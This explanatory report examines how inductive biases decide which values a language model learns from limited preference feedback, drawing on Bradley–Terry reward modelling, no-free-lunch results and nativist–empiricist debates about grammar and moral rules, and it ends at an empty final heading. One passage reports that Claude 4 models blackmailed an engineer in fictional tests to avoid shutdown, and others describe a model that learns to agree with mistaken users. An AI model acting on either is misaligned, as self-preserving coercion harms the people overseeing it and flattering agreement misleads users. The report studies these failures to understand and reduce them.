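# How inductive biases shape which values AI systems learn from limited human feedback

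## Why a few human judgments leave values undetermined

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Developers shape its behavior partly through human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and further training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. In this report, an AI system's value is a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes or responses to others, and the term doesn't imply that the system has experiences. Many different values fit the human judgments equally well, because there are far fewer judgments than situations in which people will use the model, and the judgments may miss some kinds of situation entirely.

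Which of those values the model applies in a new situation depends on its inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. A language model's inductive bias comes from its architecture (the fixed structure of the network, which is a transformer in nearly all such models), its training procedure, and the weights it already had when the feedback began. Much of the research on the subject is about how much of the result comes from the transformer itself and how much comes from the earlier training.

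### From predicted text to human approval

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. It adjusts the model's weights to predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text. Anthropic pretrained its July 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, on web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. At this stage, a model only continues the text it receives, so a user who types a question may get an answer or the rest of an imaginary forum thread.

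Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with sample conversations. In *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods, Lambert explains that training normally scores only the model's predictions of the assistant's side of each conversation, so the model learns how to respond rather than how to ask. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 good examples were enough for leading results. Lambert now says an excellent starting point takes about a million prompts.

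Besides imitating sample conversations, the model learns from preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two of its responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that this format is practical because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write it themselves. Crowd workers still make these comparisons for Anthropic, under the name "preference selection".

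Raters cannot judge every response that a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single score. The reward model starts from a base model, an already trained network, whose weights influence how it scores responses no rater has seen. Researchers have measured this influence. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of high-scoring text. Developers also penalise drift from the model as it stood before this stage, so the assistant is trained to maximise the average score minus a multiple of that drift. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the procedure, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

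### How comparisons become scores

The link between a rater's choice and a score is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability is 0.88, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. If the rater picks A in this example, the training loss is the negative logarithm of 0.88, about 0.13. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 2.13, and the next update pushes the two scores towards each other.

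*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 points to every score does not change the predicted choices, so the text warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. This indeterminacy is harmless because the ranking of responses stays the same.

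A more troublesome problem is that a single number has to summarise many influences on the rater's choice. Lambert's list of these includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's own culture and the layout of the rating page. A choice between two responses shows which one the rater preferred, but not which of their many differences led to that preference.

### Eight kinds of answer and sixteen rules

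Suppose a rater's approval of an answer depends only on whether it is true, whether it agrees with the rater's opinion, and whether it is long. These three yes-or-no features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of answer. An approval rule assigns approval or rejection to each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A rater who approves one answer and rejects another will prefer the first in a comparison.

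Suppose the rater happens to hold a correct opinion on every topic in the training prompts. An answer then agrees with the rater exactly when it is true. The feedback covers four of the eight kinds of answer, and the rater approves the true ones.

| True | Agrees | Long | Rater's verdict | Rule "true" | Rule "agrees" | Rule "both" | Rule "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
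| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| no | no | yes | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| no | no | no | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| yes | no | yes | none | approve | reject | reject | approve |
| yes | no | no | none | approve | reject | reject | approve |
| no | yes | yes | none | reject | approve | reject | approve |
| no | yes | no | none | reject | approve | reject | approve |

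The feedback fixes the verdict on four kinds of answer and leaves the other four open, so 2^4 = 16 rules fit it perfectly. The table shows the four that ignore length. The other twelve depend on it, for instance "approve long answers if they are true and short ones if they agree". All sixteen give the same verdicts in the upper half of the table and differ only in the lower half, on answers that are true and unwelcome or false and welcome. When a user is mistaken, an assistant that has learned "true" will correct the mistake, while one that has learned "agrees" will confirm it.

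The Bradley–Terry procedure does not help choose among the sixteen rules. If every approved answer gets 2 points and every rejected one gets none, all sixteen predict the same probability for every comparison the rater could make among the four covered kinds. They therefore have the same training loss, and the same accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model's calibration and its effect on later behaviour as well as held-out accuracy. Calibration would also be the same here, and checking behaviour would reveal the difference only if the test included an answer from the lower half.

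Developers worry about the same ambiguity in less artificial cases. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, Askell and Carlsmith consider an assistant that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Either concern for the user or a habit of protecting itself from blame would produce this behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith fear that training on the rule could instil the self-protective habit and carry it into other situations. They present this as a risk and cite no experiment on this particular case, but, as in the table, at least two values fit the same behaviour.

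### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) showed that a learner cannot judge unseen cases if it only discards the rules that contradict the feedback and treats the rest equally. Of the sixteen surviving rules here, eight approve a long, true answer that contradicts the rater and eight reject it, and the rules split the same way on each of the other three unseen kinds of answer. A neutral learner can therefore only repeat the judgments it has memorised. To judge anything else, it needs some ground for preferring one rule that fits the feedback to another, which Mitchell called bias.

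The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, generalises this point. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, weighted equally, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right. One learner can therefore beat another on average only if some problems are more likely than others.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through the theorem with an example similar to the table, in which bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. In the approval example, whatever verdicts a learner gives on the four unseen kinds, one of the sixteen rules makes all four correct, four rules make three correct, six make two correct, four make one correct, and one makes none correct. The average across the sixteen rules is two correct out of four.

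Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the usual reading of the no-free-lunch theorem, that all learning algorithms are equally good, claims too much. Giving equal weight to every possible labelling is itself a strong assumption, because it amounts to stipulating that past cases carry no information about future ones. Even if they are right, no learner is universal, and any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data has an inductive bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) challenge the equal weighting on empirical grounds in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, and neural networks, even with random starting weights, tend towards simple patterns too.

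That reply is partly right. Few raters switch from truth to agreement according to an answer's length, and a learner that discounts contrived rules will usually be right to do so. But "true", "agrees", "both" and "either" all remain, and none of them is contrived. The sixteen rules also differ in sensitivity, the number of single-feature changes that would flip a verdict, so a bias towards low sensitivity favours some of them over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose treating the bias as an explicit input. The user of a learning method supplies a restricted set of candidate rules, and theory then guarantees good performance relative to that set. This approach suits reward models badly because a large network can represent all sixteen rules, so the choice of network excludes none of them. Whatever favours one rule over another must be something less visible, such as the starting weights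 or the path that training takes.

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) defines the amount of inductive bias a task requires as the negative logarithm of the share of candidate rules that do well on new cases. In the example, if only "true" is acceptable, that share is 1 in 16, so the task requires 4 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Singling out one of the original 256 rules takes 8 bits, so the feedback supplied half and the learner's bias must supply the rest. If the developer could accept up to one wrong verdict among the four unseen kinds, five rules would be acceptable and the task would require only about 1.7 bits.

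With ten features instead of three, there are 1,024 kinds of answer. If truth and agreement still coincide throughout the feedback, 512 of those kinds go unseen, which leaves 512 bits of information missing. Boopathy and colleagues likewise find that tasks with more input dimensions require more inductive bias, and that neural networks carry a great deal of it compared with other flexible kinds of model. But the amount of inductive bias doesn't determine which value a system learns, since four bits are enough to pick out either "true" or "agrees" in the three-feature case.

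### Two ways for feedback to be sparse

Feedback can be sparse because there are few judgments. Raters are inconsistent, so a small sample of their choices can be misleading. If raters at large would prefer response A to response B 73 percent of the time, an estimate of that figure from ten judgments has a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a thousand judgments. Human judgments are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical contract with a data supplier costs around $500,000 and that much of the early material is discarded. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) estimates that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, though their models serve people in vastly more contexts than that.

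Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, examined how much such data leave undetermined. They trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. They then froze the network and trained ten separate scoring layers on top of it, all on the same comparisons. The ten scores for a given response typically had a variance above 3, which is a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. That spread is large, since a 2-point gap between two responses raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 50 to 88 percent. The gap between the better and the worse response also varied across the ten layers, so the layers did not differ only by a constant. This is decent evidence that the comparisons did not determine the scores. It is weaker evidence of disagreement about values,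 because some layers may have used a wider scale without ranking any pair differently, and the layers trained together for only half a pass through the data.

Errors of this sort do damage once an assistant optimises against them. In a simulation with three possible responses, Banerjee and colleagues found that a policy optimised on the noisy scores alone did worse than random choice in 39 percent of runs, compared with 0.15 percent for a policy that discounted uncertain scores. Collecting more judgments would also help, by reducing the noise itself.

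Feedback is also sparse when the judgments never distinguish between the candidate rules, so more judgments of the same kind don't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rules after the feedback equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the feedback's probabilities under the two rules. For any two of the sixteen rules, that ratio is exactly 1 after ten comparisons or ten million, so the learner keeps whatever preference it started with. An ensemble like Banerjee's may not reveal this problem, because ten reward models that share an inductive bias can all learn "agrees" and show no uncertainty.

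A single comparison of a different kind can eliminate rules that the ten million cannot. In it, the rater chooses between a short true answer that contradicts them and a short false one that agrees with them. If the rater prefers the true answer, and the choice is free of error, only four of the sixteen rules remain, and "agrees", "both" and "either" are not among them. The same result with long answers leaves only "true".

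Raters who are mistaken about a fact will often sincerely mark the false answer as better. To any single rater, the true answer and the one that matches their beliefs nearly always seem to be the same. Useful judgments on cases where the two differ have to come from people who check the facts or already know them. Developers must first suspect that truth and agreement with the rater are correlated in their data, which is easy with three labelled columns and much harder with free text.

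Anthropic has described a gap of this kind in its own training. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the limited range of situations covered by the training feedback. Nearly all the feedback on good conduct came from ordinary chat, and none came from tasks in which the model acts through software tools. In situations the feedback didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on expectations from pretraining. The researchers inferred this explanation by comparing it with two others, and they have some experimental evidence for it.

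Their attempts to fix the model also show how much the kind of data matters. Training on scenarios much like the tests, with responses that explained the model's ethical reasoning, cut the rate of misconduct from 22 percent to about 3 percent. Nearly tripling that data to 85 million tokens (fragments of text) cut it to about 1 percent, but this kind of training did not reduce misconduct on a broader set of audits that the team had held back. The team also tried data in which users face an ethical dilemma and the model advises them. Just 3 million tokens of it brought the rate to the same 1 percent and improved results more on the broader audits.

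## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in language and in morality

Children also learn rules from examples that many rules would fit, and linguists and philosophers have argued for decades about how they do it. Nativists hold that learning an ability requires built-in knowledge or biases specific to that domain, while empiricists hold that general learning mechanisms and experience are enough. The best-known argument for nativism comes from Noam Chomsky's work on grammar, and philosophers later applied it to morality.

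Nativists and empiricists both accept that the mind starts with some innate structure. Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, point out that something has to explain why humans learn to talk and rocks don't. They quote the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote that even a behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The psychologist Michael Tomasello credits children with inborn systems for recognising patterns, inferring other people's mental states and collaborating. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, still counts Tomasello as an empiricist, because none of these systems is specific to language.

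"Innate" also does not mean "present at birth". Teeth are innate, but babies are born without them. Newborns respond to a story that their mothers read aloud repeatedly in the last six weeks of pregnancy, a response they can only have learned.

### How English speakers form questions

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" by moving "is" to the front. At least two rules produce this question. One moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "is" or "can"), and another moves the auxiliary of the main clause. These two rules give the same result for every sentence with only one auxiliary, just as "true" and "agrees" gave the same result for every answer the rater saw.

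An English speaker could form a yes-no question by moving the first auxiliary to the front or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. These rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker accepts, and the second produces the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A rule that counts words would also fail, because the subject of a sentence can be any length. The correct rule depends on how words group into phrases and clauses. Chomsky called this structure dependence and took it to be a general principle of grammar.

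Dupre sets out Chomsky's argument as a schema. With question formation filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Children learning English come to form questions by moving the auxiliary of the main clause.
2. The speech they hear consists mostly of sentences on which this rule and the first-auxiliary rule agree.
3. Children have general-purpose ways of learning, including statistical inference.
4. Those ways of learning, applied to that speech, would not lead them to the main-clause rule.
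5. Therefore something innate helps them reach it.
6. That innate contribution is specific to language.

The conclusion is that children have innate equipment specific to language. Step 5 follows from the first four, but step 6 is a separate premise. Someone could accept that children have an innate bias and still deny that it is specific to grammar.

In support of step 2, Chomsky asserted that a person could live for years without hearing a sentence that decides between the two rules. Step 4 depends on the claim that the wrong rule is simpler. Finding the first auxiliary takes only a sense of word order, which people use in many other tasks, while the main-clause rule requires a concept of clauses. A learner that chose the simplest rule to fit the evidence would therefore choose the wrong one and say things like "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake that, according to Dupre, children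 never make. Laurence and Margolis centre their own version of the argument on the point that the correct principles of a language are typically no simpler or more natural than the alternatives.

Which rule is simpler depends on how the learner represents sentences. The main-clause rule is complicated for a learner that stores a sentence as a string of words, but if the learner groups words into nested phrases, "the auxiliary of the main clause" may be as short a description as "the first auxiliary". An empiricist can therefore agree that children never consider the first-auxiliary rule, and look for a general reason why they group words as they do.

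Empiricists have a harder time explaining how children learn that some sentences are impossible. "Anna will sell her car and her bike" is grammatical, but "What will Anna sell her car and?" is not. The linguist John Ross described a range of such restrictions in 1967. If children hear only acceptable sentences, nobody tells them that the question is wrong, and they might just not have heard it yet. Linguists used to call this the logical problem of language acquisition. Dupre notes that, despite the name, it rests on the empirical assumption that children learn from positive examples alone.

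### How rare the decisive sentences are

The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged step 2 in 2002. They objected that nativists had called the decisive sentences rare without counting them, and they easily found examples in ordinary text, including the *Wall Street Journal*. But newspaper text differs from the speech young children hear. Julie Legate and Charles Yang then searched transcripts of adults talking to children and found decisive questions in fewer than one sentence in a thousand. Even at one in two thousand, a child who heard a million sentences would hear 500 of them, so the count matters less than whether a small child can notice and use such sentences.

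Dupre requires the empiricist to show that decisive sentences reach every child who learns the rule, that every child can extract the rule from them, and that the same holds for every other feature of grammar children master. This is a demanding but fair standard for anyone who claims that no part of grammar is innate. Similarly, a nativist who wins the argument about English questions has established only one innate bias, not a whole grammar.

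Fiona Cowie went further in 1999, writing that Chomsky's argument "fails abysmally on both empirical and conceptual grounds" (quoted in Laurence and Margolis). Her empirical objection was that children have richer evidence than nativists allow. For instance, parents often rephrase a child's mistakes, and a child can notice that an expected form never turns up. Her conceptual objection, to step 6, was that even if general learning needs help, the help need not be knowledge of grammar.

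Laurence and Margolis defend the argument by showing how many tempting mistakes children avoid. A learner who knows that "He seems happy" becomes "Does he seem happy?" might well turn "She could go" into "Does she could go?" The psychologist Karin Stromswold examined 66,000 utterances containing auxiliaries from fourteen children and found no errors of this kind. Similar mistakes are possible in Spanish. Adding "a Maria" to the end of the Spanish for "Juan had someone fix the car" produces "Juan had Maria fix the car." The same addition to "Juan had someone shave Pedro" is ungrammatical, so the speaker has to restructure the sentence.

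They also cite Stromswold's calculation that the 23 English auxiliaries can stand in about 2.6 × 10^22 orders, while only 99 combinations are grammatical. This figure is less informative than the errors children don't make, because any learner that generalises has to discard vast numbers of possibilities. Even three yes-or-no features produced 256 approval rules. The absence of these errors is good evidence that children have a strong bias against some generalisations that look natural to an outsider. It is weaker evidence that the bias is specific to language, a question researchers have since examined by training neural networks with no built-in grammar.

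### The argument carried over to morality

*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) lists Susan Dwyer, Gilbert Harman and John Mikhail among recent moral nativists. Their hypothesis, often called universal moral grammar, is that people are born with a moral faculty that shapes which moral rules they acquire, much as Chomsky's innate grammar shapes which languages they can learn.

Much of the evidence comes from hypothetical emergencies. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) reports that typically 85 percent of people find diverting the trolley permissible, while 12 percent find pushing the man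 permissible. Both actions kill one person and save five, but the man's death in Footbridge is the means of saving the five, while the death in Switch is a side effect.

This difference is central to the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy. Roughly, it permits an action with a bad effect if the person doesn't intend that effect, the good outweighs it, and no better option exists. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) explains why Mikhail thinks children couldn't learn the doctrine. To judge in line with it, a person has to keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery (unlawful physical contact). Few parents explain any of these. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports that researchers who analysed conversations between parents and young children found little explicit moral teaching, usually in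 the form of "no!" or "don't!". Yet children as young as three show a subtle grasp of rules.

The philosopher Chandra Sripada objected that the rules children learn are fairly simple, such as "share your toys" and "don't hit other children", and that children have ample evidence for them because adults state and enforce them. Jesse Prinz, who explains moral judgment through emotion, similarly argued that adults teach children to associate bad behaviour with bad feelings by punishing them, withdrawing affection and making them feel guilty when they do wrong. On this view, children get far more correction in morals than in grammar.

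Mikhail replied that Sripada had mistaken what children acquire. Children might learn a list of simple commands without innate help, but Mikhail thinks the moral competence of even young children is more like a well-developed legal code, with implicit theories of crime, contract and agency. Neither instruction nor imitation accounts for such a code. The reply also counts against Prinz, because correction doesn't settle how broadly a rule applies. A child scolded for pushing a friend learns that this act was wrong, but not whether the contact, the intention or the friend's tears made it wrong. Preference comparisons are limited in the same way, since they show which response a person preferred but not why.

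The strength of Mikhail's reply depends on whether people have the code, and the evidence is mixed for the means/side-effect distinction. Comparing Footbridge with Switch doesn't isolate that distinction, because Footbridge also requires physical contact with the victim. Two other cases, Loop and Man-in-Front, remove the contact. In Loop, the side track circles back to the five, and only the body of a man on it will stop the trolley, so hitting him is the means of saving them. In Man-in-Front, a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so his death is a side effect. In one early study, 56 percent of participants judged Loop permissible and 72 percent judged Man-in-Front permissible. Two later studies found no gap, with 89 percent for both cases in one study and 77 percent in the other.

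Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. In studies that gave different cases to different people and used a rating scale, participants rated harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect by 0.99 standard deviations when it involved personal contact, and by 0.41 when it didn't. When the same people rated both kinds of case, the differences were 0.71 and 0.24. Joshua Greene, a psychologist who doubts that the distinction has a separate role, thinks people react to typical violence, which combines means, action and force. Feltz and May think the remaining effect is small but real. It also appears when nobody gets hurt, such as when someone uses one rare book to keep spilled bleach away from five others.

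Moral judgments are less uniform than judgments about grammar, which weakens the moral version of the argument. Almost all English speakers reject "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", but many people see no moral difference between the Loop and Man-in-Front trolley cases. An innate moral grammar has less to explain if the tendency to distinguish these cases is weak and varies between people.

### The size principle

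The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts that moral rules are richer than anything adults spell out. His 2021 book, *Rational rules*, attributes them to general-purpose statistical learning rather than a moral faculty. The central idea comes from research on how children learn words. Lopez, who worked with Nichols on the theory, describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. They applied the word to dogs in general after one example, but only to Dalmatians after three. Three Dalmatians in a row fit both meanings, but would be an odd coincidence if the word meant "dog".

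The size principle generalises this reasoning. If everything one hypothesis covers also falls under a broader one, and all the evidence fits the narrower, then the narrower is more probable, provided the two started out level. Suppose hypothesis h covers |h| equally likely cases and the learner sees n of them, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Then

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)^n

May illustrates the principle with dice. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. A six-sided die produces any given sequence of such rolls with probability (1/6)^12, and a ten-sided die with probability (1/10)^12, so the sequence is (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die. After a single roll the ratio would have been only 1.7, and after three rolls 4.6. If the friend has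 one die of each size, the six-sided die now has a probability of 83 percent and the seven-sided one 13 percent. A single roll of 8 would rule out both.

Nichols applies the principle to the difference between doing and allowing. An act-based rule forbids a person to bring about some outcome, while a consequence-based rule also forbids allowing it. Suppose a child sees adults object when people knock cups off a table. The rule might forbid only knocking cups down, or it might also forbid letting a cup fall that one could have caught. Anything that violates the narrower rule also violates the broader one, so the objections are consistent with both. But if half of all violations of the broader rule were failures to act, six objections in a row to actions would favour the narrower rule by 2^6, or 64 to 1. The child can therefore infer that failing to catch a cup is permitted without being told.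 The same reasoning gives the empiricist a reply to the logical problem of language acquisition, since the steady absence of a sentence one would expect to hear is evidence that the grammar excludes it.

Nichols treats double effect in the same way. The outcomes that people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so a child who sees adults condemn only intended harms should infer a rule against intending harm. Lopez adds that adults often show children the distinctions that nativists think nobody teaches. They may scold a child harder for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share, and a few such scenes might be enough for the child to form a general distinction between acts and omissions. May points out that many wrongs are omissions, such as not paying a debt or forgetting a birthday, and a full theory also has to explain how people learn the broader rules that cover them.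 The size principle allows children to learn these rules if they see adults object to omissions.

This argument depends on how the examples were chosen. If the friend with the dice had decided to report only rolls below 6, twelve such reports would be equally probable from every die, and the ratio would be 1 instead of 460. Ordinary preference data are closer to this case. Developers choose which answers the rater sees, and the rater only judges them, which is why ten million comparisons left the odds between "true" and "agrees" unchanged.

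A learner that applied the size principle anyway would treat the approved answers as a random sample of everything the rater would approve. The principle favours the narrowest rule that fits, whether or not anyone intended that rule, so the learner would favour "both", which approves two of the eight kinds of answer, over "true", which approves four. After twelve approvals, the factor in favour of "both" would be 2^12, or about 4,100. An assistant that had learned "both" would withhold every truth its user didn't want to hear.

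### Overhypotheses and the experiments

People do seem to learn rules narrowly. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) presents the theory and experiments on how people extend a new rule. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged further cases. If the examples all showed someone causing an outcome, participants counted other ways of causing such outcomes as violations, but not failures to prevent them. They extended the rule to such failures only if the examples had included some.

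Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough to produce this pattern in the earlier work. The size principle alone can't easily explain why participants drew this conclusion so quickly. If half the violations of the broader rule are omissions, one example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. The participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples, and a nativist can say that they were born with this expectation.

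Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn this expectation too. They use the idea of an overhypothesis, a belief about what a whole family of hypotheses is like, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in 1955. Someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found that each held only one colour can draw one marble from a new bag and guess the colour of the rest. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules, most of them act-based, can reasonably expect the next one to be act-based.

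Suppose a learner starts out regarding every possible share of consequence-based rules, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After it has seen n rules, k of them consequence-based, the probability that the next is consequence-based is (k + 1) / (n + 2). One consequence-based rule raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and three raise it to 4/5. Three act-based rules would instead lower it to 1/5.

Ayars and Nichols tested for shifts of this kind in three studies:

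| Study | What participants learned first | Result with a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three consequence-based rules, or three act-based rules | Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule forbade allowing the outcome |
| 2 | One consequence-based rule, or three | Those who had learned three were more likely to think the new rule consequence-based |
| 3 | Laws against deliberate acts, or laws that also punish accidents | Those who had seen the laws on accidents were more likely to think the new rule covered accidents |

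All three results went in the direction the theory predicts. In a review of Nichols's book, Paladino (2023) concludes that if people do acquire the preference this way, it is a flexible assumption and not an innate constraint. But the experiments don't show where the preference came from, because an inborn expectation that gives way to evidence would have produced the same results.

A simple overhypothesis also has trouble explaining the size of the shift. An adult who had already learned a hundred act-based rules would, by the formula above, give the next rule a 1 percent chance of being consequence-based, and three counterexamples would raise this only to about 4 percent. Participants who changed their expectations noticeably after three rules were probably treating the rules in the experiment as a separate family. Their shift shows how fast people can form an overhypothesis, but it is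 little evidence about the one they already had.

Evidence from children is less favourable to Nichols. Partington and colleagues showed participants members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule, and asked whether the rule applied only to that group or to others as well. The 480 adults responded to the statistics of the examples broadly as the theory predicts. Among the 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds did too, but the five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to everyone whatever the examples were. Both adults and children also favoured inclusive rules more than a Bayesian model with no prior preference would. If statistical inference about scope appears only at seven, it can't explain the distinctions about whom a rule covers that children already draw at three.

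Experiments on what people assume where no rule applies fit the theory better. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) examines the same kind of gap as the unseen half of the approval table. Participants who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was permitted, and those who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. With one rule of each kind, they still tended to treat the rest as permitted, though less so when an action might do harm. Mikhail attributes this presumption of liberty to innate moral grammar. Nichols thinks people infer it from a teacher's choice of examples, since a teacher who lists what is forbidden presumably regards the rest as allowed.

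Adults also adjust how they make moral decisions when they see the results. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes four experiments in which people faced a series of 13 dilemmas. In the first dilemma, between 50 and 55 percent chose the option favored by cost–benefit reasoning over the one that followed a moral rule. People then changed their approach more systematically when cost–benefit reasoning led to good outcomes than when following rules did. One likely reason is that cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy that applies to every dilemma, while the relevant rule differed between dilemmas. Feedback may therefore carry over more readily to new cases when one general principle explains it.

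Both *Learning social rules* and May object that people do more with rules than infer their scope. The blog post argues that reading an arbitrary rule narrowly makes sense, but that people can also ask what a moral rule is for and extend it wherever that purpose applies. A law that lets men vote but not women is too narrow by this standard, since any purpose it serves would apply to women too. May gives the example of Americans whose children came out as gay. Many had accepted a relationship in their own family while condemning others like it, and they resolved the conflict by accepting the others. Statistical learning from examples of violations doesn't describe that change well.

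### What remains in dispute

Nativists object that Nichols's theory assumes children already have the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong, and already have the candidate rules in mind. The theory also explains how children could learn moral rules by statistics without establishing that they do, and it does not yet cover topics such as self-defence, negligence and the duty to rescue. Other Bayesian theories also assume this kind of starting knowledge. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) models moral learning as inferring how much weight other people give to abstract principles for valuing one another's interests, but the model supplies the kinds of principle that can be weighted.

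Both sides accept that, as Mitchell showed for learning in general, a learner without a bias can't go beyond its examples. They disagree about whether the bias is specific to morality and whether it is itself learned. Endress and Ahmed (2022) address the first question for social learning, and suggest that people may work out what a group finds morally acceptable with generic mechanisms like those they use for language.

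Whether a bias is innate is a separate question from whether it is specific to one domain. The size principle is general and may well be innate. The expectation that rules will be act-based is specific to rules, but on Nichols's account it is learned. Pretraining could likewise give a language model biases that are specific in content but learned from earlier examples, before any rater compares its answers. The model's architecture, by contrast, is set before training, so any bias that comes from the architecture alone is innate in the nativist's sense, whether or not it concerns morality.

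## What is built into a transformer and what pretraining adds

The word "innate" applies less clearly to a language model's weights than to its architecture, because each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage produced. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) notes that writers have given the term more than two dozen meanings, and uses it for whatever a system acquires independently of learning.

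When a model begins to learn from preference comparisons, its generalisations could come from its architecture, its random initial weights, or what pretraining did to those weights. Marcus's definition covers the first two. It excludes what the model learned from text, even though the model learned this before any preference comparisons were made.

### Nativists and empiricists on machines

Marcus describes the cognition of a person or machine as a function of four things:

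cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus's test case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go without human games. DeepMind said it started "tabula rasa", but Marcus replies that its programmers had built in the rules of Go, a search through possible moves and replies, a method that exploits the symmetry of the board, and convolutional layers, which detect a pattern of stones wherever it occurs. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no built-in game rules or search, so it came closer to a blank slate.

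In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) accepts most of these facts but draws a different conclusion. Locke and Hume denied that people have innate ideas but assumed innate faculties such as memory and imagination. Buckner therefore asks whether a built-in feature is useful in many domains or only in one. Searching through possible moves is consistent with empiricism if the same mechanism works on many other problems, while tuning the convolutional layers to Go is more suspect.

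Marcus and Buckner are partly arguing about a label. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus (2022) writes that nativists need not believe in innate knowledge of particular domains, only that something nontrivial is innate. A transformer has much built-in machinery, nearly all of it general, so it could count as nativist for Marcus and empiricist for Buckner. For learning values, it matters more whether the model contains anything specific to values before feedback, and how it got there.

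Poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments apply poorly to machines that learn language, because developers can simply supply more text. Dupre's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, while recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Preference comparisons are much harder to collect in bulk because a person has to make each one, so the argument is stronger for values than for grammar. It implies that something other than the comparisons determines which of the values that fit them a model learns, but it doesn't establish whether developers built this in or the model learned it from text.

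### Whether pretraining counts as innate

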